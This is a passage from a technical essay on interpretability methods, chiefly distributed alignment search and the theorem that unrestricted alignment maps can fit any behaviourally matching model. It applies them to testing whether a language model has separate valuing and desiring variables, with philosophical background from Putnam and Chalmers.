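The researcher first picks a layer and a token. The layer has to be late enough for the network to have computed w and l from the sentences that imply them, and the token has to come before the question so that the verdict run and the choice run share the state. Swapping the state at one token doesn't replace the states at other tokens, so later layers can still get the base prompt's cues from those. A sensible token to try is therefore one where the information is likely to have been combined, such as the last one before the question. No theory specifies which layer to use, so researchers try several.

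The researcher then chooses how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the researcher might assign the first 64 coordinates to V and the next 64 to D, and leave the other 3,968 unassigned. Too few coordinates may not hold the whole variable, but too many will also include other information.

To swap V, the researcher runs the network on the base and the source, rotates both hidden states, replaces V's coordinates in the base with those from the source, and rotates back. If h_b and h_s are the two hidden states and R is the rotation, the new state is

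h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P_VRh_s)

P_V keeps V's coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and P₀ keeps every coordinate except V's. To swap D as well, possibly from another source t, the researcher adds P_DRh_t inside the brackets and removes D's coordinates from P₀.

In the two-number hidden state from earlier, suppose V lies along (0.6, 0.8) and D along (−0.8, 0.6). The base state (3, 1) is at 2.6 along V's direction and −1.8 along D's. The source state (0, 2) is at 1.6 and 1.2. Swapping in the source's V value moves the base by 1.6 − 2.6 = −1 along V's direction, which gives (2.4, 0.2). Both numbers in the state have changed, but its position along D's direction is still −1.8.

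Then the optimiser trains R. It starts from a random rotation and makes small adjustments that raise the probability of the answers the high-level model predicts. If X is the variable (or pair of variables) swapped and y\* is the prediction, the loss is

loss(R) = −Σ log p(y\* after swapping X from s into b)

The sum runs over pairs of prompts, over the swaps of V, of D and of both, and over the two questions. This is the cross-entropy loss that Geiger and colleagues use, written for a high-level model that gives one definite answer. The network's weights stay frozen, so training changes only the choice of coordinates.

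Last, the researcher computes the IIA on pairs not used in training. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses two test splits, one with new entities in familiar prompt templates and another with familiar entities in new templates. The equivalent here would be one split with new activities in place of the walk and another with new wordings of the cues. A rotation that works only on the wordings it was trained on is probably picking up a feature of those wordings.

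Choosing the sizes by trial and error takes a lot of compute, so *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns them together with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to take from the source. The weights start out soft, so the optimiser can move the boundary of V's block, and they harden towards 0 or 1 during training. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the rotation alone has 16.8 million parameters, which gives a lot of freedom to a method meant to find structure the network already has.

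### Keeping V and D apart

For the two-system model, DAS should search for V and D together rather than one at a time, because separate searches can return overlapping subspaces, or even the same one twice. A single rotation that gives V and D disjoint blocks of coordinates prevents this overlap, and training on both at once penalises a block for V that also changes D.

With disjoint blocks, the method assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace and that these subspaces are at right angles (Laird 2024, *Distributed Alignment Search*). If the network stored V and D along directions only 60° apart, a swap along V's direction would also transfer some of D. A rotation could not separate them, though a more general linear map could.

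The results also need two scores for each variable, because moving V and leaving D alone are different achievements. *RAVEL* supplies them. Its test cases are attributes of things like cities. If a block of coordinates holds the continent, then copying that block from a prompt about Tokyo should change the answer to "Paris is in the continent of" from Europe to Asia. The same swap in a prompt about the language of Paris should still give French. The cause score is the share of swaps after which the targeted attribute takes the source's value. The isolation score is the share after which the other attributes keep the base's value, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is their mean:

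disentanglement = ½ (cause + isolation)

In the walk example, the outputs divide up as follows.

| Swap | Should take the source's value (cause) | Should keep the base's value (isolation) |
|---|---|---|
| V | Verdict, and choice when k = 1 | Choice when k = 0 |
| D | Choice when k = 0 | Verdict, and choice when k = 1 |

Without the entries for k = 1, a verdict-only network would get the maximum on all four scores. These entries are easy to forget because the verdict and the choice with k = 0 already seem to measure V and D cleanly. The pairs should again differ in both w and l, or the isolation scores will be high even if the variables aren't isolated.

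Huang and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama2-7B. Ordinary DAS, trained only to change the target, scored 56.5% for disentanglement on new entities and 57.3% on new templates. Adding the isolation terms to the loss raised these scores to 60.1% and 65.6%. Replacing the whole hidden state scored about 40%. Larger subspaces generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score, so it is easy to inflate either score alone by changing the subspace's size.

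Some pairs of attributes could not be separated, even with the isolation terms. A swap that changed a city's country tended to change its language too, and latitude and longitude were similarly linked. The five methods that Huang and colleagues trained with labels all had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the entanglement is in the network and not in any one method. Language and continent, however, could be separated. If what people want and what they approve of are linked in training text about as closely as countries and languages are, V and D could easily be inseparable too.

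### Early results

Geiger and colleagues used DAS to get their perfect IIA on the matching task, for the high-level model with one variable per pair. The network was tiny, with three layers of 16 or 32 neurons in the reported runs, and the perfect score came from its first layer. In that layer, an exhaustive search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60, and the neuron-aligned version closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. A search restricted to neurons would therefore have missed the structure that DAS found.

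The scores were much lower deeper in the network, at most 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third. This drop disappeared when Sutter and colleagues reran the experiment with more flexible maps, so it doesn't show that the network uses the two variables early and then discards them. The published figures are also the best of three training runs, measured on the pairs used for training. Geiger and colleagues did test DAS on random networks that had learned nothing. DAS could not raise the IIA when the network was small, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

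Wu and colleagues moved to a language model that nobody had trained for the task. Alpaca, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters, had to say yes if a price fell between two given amounts and no otherwise. It was right 85% of the time on the range of prices they used. Four high-level models solve the task perfectly:

- one variable for whether the price is above the lower limit
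- two variables, one for each limit
- a variable for the midpoint of the range, from which the model measures the price's distance
- a variable for the range as a whole

Boundless DAS gave the two models with limit checks an IIA at or above Alpaca's own accuracy. The midpoint and whole-range models peaked at about 0.72. Wu and colleagues measured baselines with a random rotation, which gave about 0.50 for the limit checks and 0.60 for the other two. The accepted limit-check models therefore beat their baseline by about 35 points, while the rejected models beat theirs by 12.

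A test of valuing and desiring would need this kind of comparison, in which several models give the same answers but only some still match the network after the swaps. However, the first two models are not rivals, since one is a coarser version of the other, as in the matching task. Neither model resembles a person in conflict, because both checks contribute to one answer and no output depends on one check alone, whereas the verdict depends on V alone.

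### Where the method stands now

Mueller and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods on the same tasks. Among the methods they tried for locating variables, DAS had the best results overall, ahead of methods that select individual neurons or use features learned without a high-level model. This is partly because DAS is the only one that uses the high-level model to build its coordinates.

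In the multiple-choice tasks, the hypothesis was that a model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Some source prompts differed from the base prompt in both the correct position and the letters. With these, swapping the position variable should give the base's letter at the source's position, while swapping the answer variable should give the source's letter. The two swaps should therefore produce different outputs from the same pair of prompts, as swapping V and swapping D should on a conflict prompt.

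DAS found the position variable in every model tested. In the best layer, its IIA was 91–100% on simple colour questions and 84–88% on school science questions. Swapping the whole hidden state in the best layer moved the answer letter perfectly or almost perfectly, but its IIA for position reached only 68–77% in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 because it moved both variables at once. The coordinates DAS learned could therefore move position more selectively than a swap of the whole hidden state.

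Results were poor for two-digit addition, where the high-level model had a variable for whether the ones column carries a 1 into the tens. The best layer reached 65% in Llama-3.1, and 35% in Gemma-2, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. They suggest that the two models differ because Llama-3.1 encodes a two-digit number as one token and Gemma-2 does not. They add that neither model may have a carry variable, or that the variable may exist in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

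The benchmark has stayed open to new methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered two methods for locating variables and made significant gains, using low-dimensional and non-linear projections. One team is a small sample, and a gain from a non-linear map is harder to interpret than a gain from a rotation, since part of it may come from the map's flexibility.

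### Three routes to a pronoun

Language models often get pronouns wrong when a text mentions more than one person. In a typical test, the text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and the model has to supply a pronoun for the technician. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three mechanisms. Group binding stores the technician together with "they" and gives the right answer. Recency repeats the latest pronoun, "she". Stereotype uses the pronoun stereotypically associated with the occupation, "he".

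This case is closer to valuing and desiring than anything in the benchmark, because the mechanisms jointly affect a single output and each would determine it if the others were absent. Trinley and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on six language models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. In the initial search over layers, the best IIA for each mechanism was between 0.60 and 1.00, so every mechanism was recoverable somewhere in every model. A weighted mixture of the three accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' answers, more than any single mechanism did.

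The mixture is good evidence for competition but weaker evidence for the learned subspaces, because Trinley and colleagues fit it by swapping whole hidden states, without using the rotations.

Trinley and colleagues also tested whether the three subspaces were distinct. For each mechanism, they built a set of prompts meant to isolate it, then froze the three rotations and tested each one on all three sets. The recency subspace was distinct from the other two. In Gemma-2, its rotation scored 0.99 on the recency prompts and 0.12 and 0.00 on the other sets. The scores for the group-binding and stereotype rotations rose and fell together, and the researchers concluded that these two behave as one overlapping subspace. On the prompts meant to isolate group binding, the group-binding rotation did not score highest in any of the six models.

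V and D would both attach a rating to the same option based on different evidence, much as group binding and stereotype both connect a pronoun to an occupation based on different evidence. Searching for V and D separately might therefore give two high scores for what is largely one subspace, and only a cross-test of this kind would reveal the overlap.

### A carry that would not move

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used probes to look for information about carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as it wrote out its working for addition problems. At the end of the prompt, the probes identified whether a column receives a carry with 71–74% accuracy, compared with 57% from always guessing the more common value.

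Dalton then trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems that differed in the carry into one column. In each pair, reversing the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer, so a swap with no effect scores zero. Dalton tried four layers and two positions, compared three training runs for the best of them, and tested the best run on 64 new pairs.

| | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
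|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in the learned subspace, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Predicted answer after the swap, tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Predicted answer after the swap, held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Other digits unchanged, held-out pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The held-out figures amount to one success in 64 and eight in 64. The subspaces took up about half the hidden state, yet swapping them did not move the carry. In the earlier version of the model, the swaps also disturbed the other digits more than a third of the time. Pushing the state along the probe's direction worked no better than pushing it in random directions, and copying the full states of eight tokens at a later layer never produced the predicted answer.

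These percentages are not comparable with the benchmark's 65% for Llama-3.1, because the output should not change for some of the benchmark's pairs. Dalton's model also wrote out its reasoning, so it may have read a carry from its own text or recomputed it later. In either case, a swap at one token would have little effect.

### What a failed search excludes

Dalton cautions that the carry might be spread over several tokens or layers, or stored non-linearly. The search might also have looked in the wrong places or trained badly, or the model might not use carries in the assumed form. Wu and colleagues note more generally that when DAS finds no alignment, the search could easily be at fault. The optimiser can get stuck on a poor rotation, so they ran each search from three random starting points and kept the best result.

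A failed search for V and D is evidence against the claim that, at the layers and tokens tried, the network holds V and D in separate linear subspaces of roughly the sizes allowed and uses them as the two-system model describes. That claim could still be true, because the optimiser may have missed the right rotation. The failed search gives very little evidence about whether the network has two systems somewhere else or in some other form.

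If a researcher fails to find V and D at a location, copying the entire hidden state there between prompts with the same k helps show how informative the failure is. If the verdict and choice don't switch to the source's answers, the network is getting w or l from somewhere else, and the failure is no evidence against the two-system model. If they do switch, the location carries the information the outputs need, and the failure to split the state into V and D starts to favour the merged model, at least for that location and for rotations.

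The researcher can also check that DAS can find a variable that exists. In the benchmark, DAS found the position variable in Llama-3.1 but only faint signs of a carry variable, so the weak result for carries can't be explained by a general failure of DAS on that model. A test for V and D could include a similar control by also searching for a variable that the network almost certainly uses in the same prompts, such as k. A better control would be a network deliberately trained to have separate V and D variables. If DAS could not recover them there, its failure to find them in an ordinary language model would not be evidence that the model lacks them.

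Checking the IIA on the training pairs is also useful. If it is high on them but low on held-out pairs, the rotation has overfitted to the training examples, and more varied prompts might help. If it is low on both, more prompts probably won't help, and the researcher should try a different location, a larger subspace or a different high-level model. A more flexible alignment map would very likely raise the score too, but a high score from it would be much weaker evidence that the network contains V and D.

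## The theorem that any network can be fitted to any model

A more flexible alignment map is harder to trust because it can produce the match by itself. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers allow every invertible map, almost any network matches every high-level model that gives the same answers. A rival model with only four internal states shows how this can happen.

### A rival that stores the same information differently

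The two-system model stores V and D. Imagine a rival that stores V and E, where E is 1 if V and D agree and 0 if they don't. When the rival needs D, it works it out from the other two:

V = w
E = 1 if w = l, otherwise 0
verdict = V
choice = V if k = 1 or E = 1, otherwise 1 − V

This recoded rival gives the same answers as the two-system model on all eight prompts, but their answers can differ after a swap. In the first worked swap, the base was w = 1, l = 0, k = 0 and the source was w = 0, l = 1, k = 0. E is 0 on both. Copying V alone from the source changes V to 0 and leaves E at 0, so the rival's choice is 1 − 0 = 1. The two-system model predicts 0, because D should still be 0. In the rival, E = 0 means only that judgment and attraction disagree, so reversing the judgment also reverses the attraction.

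The rival scores 48 out of 64 pairs when we swap V, 48 when we swap E as though it were D, and 64 when we swap both. All the errors occur in pairs where the base has k = 0 and the source has a different w. Based on these scores, a researcher would reject the two-system model.

A change of coordinates reverses that result. Each of the rival's four states corresponds to one combination of V and D:

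| Stored V | Stored E | Recoded V | Recoded D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No two rows have the same recoded values, so the recoding is invertible. To swap V, we now recode both states, swap V in the new coordinates and convert back. The base state (V = 1, E = 0) becomes V = 1, D = 0. The source's V is 0, so the swap gives V = 0, D = 0, which converts back to V = 0, E = 1. From that state the rival outputs a verdict of 0 and a choice of 0, as the two-system model predicts. The outputs also match the model's predictions on every other pair, so each kind of swap scores 64.

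If the rival's V and E lay along two axes of the hidden state, no rotation within that plane could perform the recoding. The four states would form a square whose diagonals share a midpoint. A rotation, like any linear map, sends midpoints to midpoints, so the diagonals would still cross. But the recoding turns them into opposite sides of a square, which don't meet, with D = 1 on one side and D = 0 on the other.

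It isn't obvious whether D was already in the rival network or the recoding created it. The network does contain enough information to compute D. But damaging V alone would also change what attracts the agent, which wouldn't happen if the network stored D separately. Changing coordinates seemed harmless for the two neurons that held their inputs along axes tilted by 20°, but here it hides a difference that matters to anyone looking for independent sources of motivation.

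### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem covers every swap whose values come from real runs, including runs that already contain swaps. These are the swaps that researchers test in practice. Write N(b; X ← s) for the network's output on the base b after swapping the coordinates of the variables X from the source s, and H(b; X ← s) for the high-level model's prediction. The theorem states that some alignment map, made up of one invertible map per layer, gives

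N(b; X ← s) = H(b; X ← s)

for every base, every source and every set of variables, even if each variable has its own source. The IIA is then 100%, and each variable needs only one coordinate. There are five assumptions:

1. It is possible to list the inputs one after another, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
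4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in the order in which the high-level model computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input, so it agrees with the high-level model whenever nobody intervenes.

The first assumption holds for text and digital images, but not for networks whose inputs can be any real numbers. The second is less certain, because many networks replace negative numbers with zero at some point, which can merge two states into one. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights satisfy this assumption with probability 1. Two different inputs could end in the same state only if some weight equaled one exact value, and a weight drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of doing that.

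The proof ignores rounding and treats the states of all the tokens in a layer as one state. For a single token, such as the last one before the question, the same property is only a conjecture. For trained models, Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered most of a text from its embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to summarise it.

The third assumption could fail because a language model's vocabulary is much larger than its hidden state, so some tokens might never be the most likely output. Earlier research found that this rarely happens. In the walk example, only four pairs of answers matter, and the eight prompts already produce all of them. The fourth assumption is easy to meet when the high-level model has two variables and the network has thousands of numbers per state. The fifth already holds because the researcher discarded every wording on which the network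 doesn't give the answers in the table.

So a test for V and D comes close to meeting all five assumptions if the map covers a whole layer. If the map covers only one token, later layers can still use information from the other tokens, so there may be some pairs of answers that no state at that token can produce. In that case, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network can be fitted to the model.

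### How the proof builds the map

The proof in the paper's appendix works through the network layer by layer, but a version for one layer and the eight walk prompts is enough to show the idea. The prompts are numbered in the order of the table, so prompt 4 has w = 0, l = 1, k = 1 and prompt 6 has w = 1, l = 0, k = 1.

The first step gives each prompt's hidden state three new coordinates, one for V, one for D and one left over. The map writes the prompt's number into all three, so the state for prompt 6 becomes (6, 6, 6). The map is invertible so far, because every prompt has its own hidden state. V's coordinate determines V, but only in the sense that one can look up prompt 6 and find that it has w = 1. The same is true of D. If the list of prompts is infinite, each coordinate needs infinitely many distinct values, which the real numbers provide.

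Swapping V from prompt 4 into prompt 6 gives (4, 6, 6). No prompt produces this triple, so nothing yet determines which hidden state it stands for. But the triple does determine the two-system model's prediction. With V = 0 from prompt 4, and D = 0 and k = 1 from prompt 6, the verdict and the choice should both be 0.

In the last step, we define (4, 6, 6) to stand for some hidden state from which the network gives exactly those answers. Such a state exists by the third assumption. Since a very small change to a hidden state barely changes the output probabilities, nearby states give the same answers. There are enough of these states to give each list we need to place its own, so the map remains invertible.

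With three coordinates and eight prompts, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 lists. Eight come from ordinary runs and the other 504 from swaps. Once each of the 504 has a suitable hidden state, the IIA is 100%. Any invertible rule works for hidden states that neither runs nor swaps produce. If the high-level model has variables at several depths, the leftover coordinates carry the earlier values forward and the construction repeats at the next layer.

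None of these steps depended on how the network works. Suppose it is the verdict-only network, in which V never affects the choice. An ordinary swap of V from prompt 4 into prompt 6 gives a verdict of 0 and a choice of 1, which reveals that V doesn't affect the choice. With the constructed map, the same swap gives 0 and 0, because we picked the new hidden state to produce those outputs. The new state replaces the whole layer, including whatever carried w to the choice by the separate route. We worked out the right answers when we built the map, and the network only converted a state into an output.

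### Passing tells us nothing new

The fifth assumption limits "any model" to models that pass the behavioural test. This excludes the model with a single binary score and the one in which the choice always follows D, because both give wrong answers on some prompts. If a network gives the right answers on all eight prompts, some map fits it to the two-system model, and other maps fit it to the verdict-only model, the chain, the merged model and the recoded rival.

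A test result supports a hypothesis only if the result would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false. With unrestricted maps, the network was certain to pass once its behaviour matched the model's. Passing therefore adds no evidence beyond the network's behaviour on the eight prompts.

Failure to find a map would be uninformative too. If a suitable map must exist, a failed search shows only that the optimiser got stuck or that the maps it tried were too simple. So the test is informative about the network only if researchers restrict the maps in advance or require more of them than a high score. The theorem doesn't cover rotations, but simple maps produce false positives of their own, which *Parasite Features* (2026) discusses.

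### What training finds

The theorem establishes that a map exists, but not whether anyone could find it. The map in the proof is closer to a look-up table than to anything an optimiser is likely to produce, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. They therefore also trained three kinds of map. The simplest keeps the neurons as they are and searches for the best group. The second is a rotation. The third is a RevNet, a small neural network that stays invertible because each step changes one half of the state by an amount that depends only on the other half, so the change can always be subtracted. Adding layers makes a RevNet more flexible. They scored all three kinds on swaps held out of training.

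The flexible maps that removed the drop in the deeper layers on the matching task were ten-layer RevNets. A RevNet also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. That network had learned nothing about matching, so most of the agreement must have come from the map. The near-perfect scores in the deeper layers therefore don't establish that the variables were there in non-linear form, though they may have been.

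A second task shows the problem more clearly, because Sutter and colleagues chose which variables the network would use. The input is three pairs of items. Let a, b and c stand for whether the first, second and third pairs match. The network must compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", which is logically equivalent to "b and (a or c)". One high-level model has a variable for "a and b" and another for "b and c". A second has one for b and another for "a or c". Both models solve the task perfectly, just as the two-system model and its recoded rival both give the right answers about the walk.

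Sutter and colleagues trained a network to hold the first model's variables in separate neurons of its second layer, then tested it for both models. With a rotation, the first model fitted that layer perfectly and the second scored only about 0.75. When they repeated the experiment with a network trained to hold the second model's variables, the first model scored about 0.65. With a RevNet, which is a more flexible map, both models fitted both networks perfectly or almost perfectly. The test could therefore identify the mechanism that the researchers had built in when it used a rotation, but not when it used a RevNet.

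They then turned to Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. In the task, called indirect object identification, a text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The language model has to supply "Juana". The high-level model has one inner variable, for whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other name.

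Only the two larger of the four Pythia models tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, ever learn this task. Yet RevNets reached perfect IIA on all four Pythia models before those models had any training. On the two smaller models, IIA was lower after training, perhaps because their hidden states had become concentrated in a few directions and the RevNet had trouble telling them apart.

For the largest model, an eight-layer RevNet scored close to 100% at every stage of the model's training, although the model only began to succeed at the task at around step 3,000. The rotation's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model stores the variable linearly, but that they can't give a formal reason why it should.

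These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task. The proof suggests why that assumption matters so little in practice. Every coordinate identifies the whole input, so a swap between any two different prompts creates a state that no ordinary run produces. The map can assign any output to that state. The network's own answers constrain the map only when the base and the source are the same prompt.

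The search for a map sometimes failed. One high-level model for the matching task has the identity of the first item as its only variable, and on trained networks its accuracy stayed near 50% even with a RevNet. A perfect map exists if the theorem's assumptions hold, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why the RevNet hadn't found one. It reached over 99% accuracy on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million, because it lacked the capacity to memorise that many swaps.

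The capacity was missing even though the hidden states still distinguished the inputs. Among 1.28 million random inputs, no two produced the same hidden state, and ten repetitions gave the same result. But some of the states were very close together. In the network's third layer, the nearest states that agreed on which pairs matched were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for states that disagreed. Among the inputs, the corresponding distances were 0.085 and 0.16. The network's answer depends on the first item only through whether it matches the second, so training had shrunk the differences that encode the item's identity to almost nothing.

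V and D are unlikely to have that protection. The two-system model needs only w and l, and a network that gives the right answers has to keep both available. If a RevNet can recover a distinction between "a and b" and "b" from a network trained on the other, it can probably recode a verdict-only network too, though nobody has tried it on this example.

The other failure occurred when Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that had not appeared in training. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but the names were not. With entirely new names, the RevNet no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it still scored 100%, and the rotation did reasonably well too. So the map for the untrained network relied on the particular names used in training, while the one for the trained network captured something more general. Generalisation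 may therefore help to separate real matches from manufactured ones, but this comparison between a trained and an untrained network doesn't show that new names would separate two rival models of the same trained network.

The search can also miss a map that exists. Five versions of the 410-million-parameter model were trained from different random starts, and the search found no map that fitted one of them, even though it had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they hadn't tuned the search well enough. On an untrained model, the map's error barely moved for thousands of steps before it suddenly dropped, so a researcher who stopped early would have reported a failure.

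Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the maps as strikingly difficult to find and say that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. That is true of the first-item model, but it doesn't fit the other results, in which reversible networks learned perfect or near-perfect maps for networks that couldn't do the task at all.

### Putnam, Searle and Chalmers

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before anyone trained an alignment map. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle similarly claimed that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. Shagrir explains in *Computation, Implementation,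 Cognition* that these claims threaten the idea that having a mind consists in having the right computational organisation, because a rock would have the same organisation as a person.

Putnam's argument depends on how little the definition requires. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. In the same period, a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, r₁ to r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. This works because the rock is never in exactly the same state twice, so we can group its states however we like. The theorem about networks uses its second assumption in much the same way.

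Chalmers (1994), in *On implementing a computation*, replied that a system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Putnam's mapping covers one sequence of events and leaves out what the rock would have done if it had started in a different state. Chalmers also used automata whose states have several components, which must correspond to parts of the physical system. In *Does a rock implement every finite-state automaton?* (1996), he argued that these requirements make implementing a given automaton a very strong constraint. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period any open system implements the particular sequence of states an automaton goes through when it runs a program.

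Causal abstraction includes both of Chalmers's demands. Interchange interventions test what would happen if a variable had a different value, and V and D must have separate coordinates. But according to Geiger, Harding and Icard, the new theorem amounts to an even stronger triviality argument than the old ones, and it probably applies to every causal account of implementation that philosophers have proposed.

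Whether the theorem defeats Chalmers's reply depends on what counts as a part. If V and D have to be separate groups of neurons, the map cannot recode anything and the theorem doesn't apply. But that rule would also exclude the network with tilted axes, where the hypothesis was right. If researchers can instead choose the parts by choosing the coordinates, requiring the parts to be separate rules out little.

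The theorem is also narrower than Putnam's in one way, since it applies only to networks that already give the right answers, whereas Putnam's applies even to a rock. Nobody can use it to show that a network trained to label photographs has V and D. This restriction helps little with the present question, because the rivals that matter all give the right answers.

### A guarantee of control

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but keep their definition of implementation. They hold that a causal explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome and what would happen if things were otherwise. On that view, they argue, even a very complicated map is acceptable. Whenever the two-system model predicts what would happen if V or D were different, the map provides an operation on the network that has the predicted effect. The operations are also modular, so we can set V without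 disturbing D. The proof could then be used to control a network in terms of any high-level model that fits its behaviour.

Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem to an older family of results, including one from 1970 by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby about systems that regulate other systems. According to those results, which people usually take as good news, anything that behaves competently enough must contain a certain kind of internal structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't claim that every true statement about implementation explains much. An explanation should usually also let us predict how the system will behave on untried inputs, and they say the choice of map matters for that.

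Suppose an engineer wants the network to pick the walk while still naming television as best. A map built as in the proof gives the engineer this control, but only because its builder already knew which answers each combination of V and D should give and found a hidden state for each. With that knowledge, the engineer could install the right hidden state directly, so V and D would add nothing.

The larger difficulty is that the theorem also guarantees a map for every rival model. Swapping V on prompts with k = 1 must change the choice if the two-system model is right and leave it unchanged if the verdict-only model is right. Yet the same network has one map under which the swap changes the choice and another under which it doesn't. If control were enough for having two systems, the network would have both a valuing variable that moves it to act and one that never does. Watson's distinction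 is about where an agent's motivation comes from, which shouldn't depend on the coordinates someone else uses to intervene on the agent. A surgeon who could put a brain into any state could make a wholehearted person act like a conflicted one, but that wouldn't show that the person had been conflicted all along.

The same problem affects what the variables represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that an internal state often gets its meaning from its causal role, and they warn that lax rules about maps will allow too many claims about representation. V is a candidate for valuing because of its role in the two-system model. If a map can give that role to some coordinate in any network with the right behaviour, the role is no longer a reason to call the coordinate a value.

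The guarantee also covers only the outputs used to construct the map. The hidden state that stands for (4, 6, 6) has to produce the right verdict and the right choice, but the theorem doesn't constrain the network's output for other questions, such as whether it would recommend the walk to a friend in the same situation.

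## Restrictions and controls that could keep the test informative

Researchers can make it possible for a network to fail the test for V and D by forbidding most alignment maps before the search starts. They can also penalise complicated maps, test each map on choices not used to fit it, and run the same search on networks whose structure they already know. Each measure excludes only some false matches.

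### Allowing only linear maps

The recoded rival, which stores V and E, shows what a linear restriction excludes. Let every variable take the values −1 and 1 in place of 0 and 1, so that E is 1 when V and D agree and −1 when they don't. Then

D = V × E

No linear map can compute this product from V and E, for the same reason that no rotation could do the recoding. So swaps made through a linear map should often give the wrong answer.

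But this protection is local. The network needed l to compute E, and when k = 0 it must recompute V × E to choose. If a copy of l survives in the hidden state, a linear map can find a direction for D there, even if the network doesn't use that direction. A linear map can also combine an unused direction with one that affects the output. *Parasite Features* explains some false positives this way.

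The usual justification for the restriction is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, which covers every feature a network uses, from a weak form, which covers only some. It collects experimental reports of directions for latitude and longitude, political leaning, refusal and the sentiment of film reviews. Sentiment is probably the closest of these to V, since it is also an evaluation. Another survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), cites a linear probe that separates true from false statements across many topics.

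Another reason to expect directions is that the components of a transformer start by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, so a component can read a direction in one step. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this kind of readability a decent heuristic. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the proofs that training favours linear structure apply only to the last layer, just before the network converts its state into a prediction. V and D should be available well before that. Linearity may also depend on how often the training text mentions something. In one study, researchers found linear representations of common relations, such as between a country and its capital, but not of rare ones, such as between a company and its chief executive.

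The strong form is false, because small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences stored a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's place in the sequence in the vector's length. If a network stored V and D that way, no rotation could separate them into different coordinates.

Language models have curved representations too, and there is now evidence that the curvature matters for behaviour. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the hidden states for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, which was a loop for weekdays and months and an open line for letters and ages. They fitted another curve to the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves correlated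 at 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for weekdays, letters and ages. Straight-line distances between the hidden states correlated with distances along the output curve at between 0.36 and 0.89. When the researchers moved the hidden state along its curve from one day to another, the model's answer passed through the days in order. When they moved it in a straight line, the answer jumped between days that aren't adjacent.

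This seems to conflict with Geiger, Harding and Icard's statement that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model. The conflict is partly about what "non-linear" means. The weekday loop is curved, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it inside a 64-dimensional linear subspace. A swap copies in a position from a real run, and that position is already on the loop, so a rotation could swap weekdays correctly if the block of coordinates was large enough.

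Curvature does more harm to intermediate values. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) moved a model's hidden states halfway from those for a normal distribution centred on 300 towards those for one centred on 700. When the output was centred on 500, it was much too spread out. A V that is either 0 or 1 avoids this problem, but steering a graded V in a straight line might cause it.

A feature can also look non-linear because the researcher has defined it badly. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes identified whether a stone was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but identified whether it belonged to the player about to move with 99% accuracy. If each property is coded as −1 or 1, a stone's colour is the product of whether it belongs to that player and which colour that player has, which is the same formula as the recoded rival's.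 Similarly, if a search for "the walk is better" fails, the network may instead represent "the option mentioned first is better".

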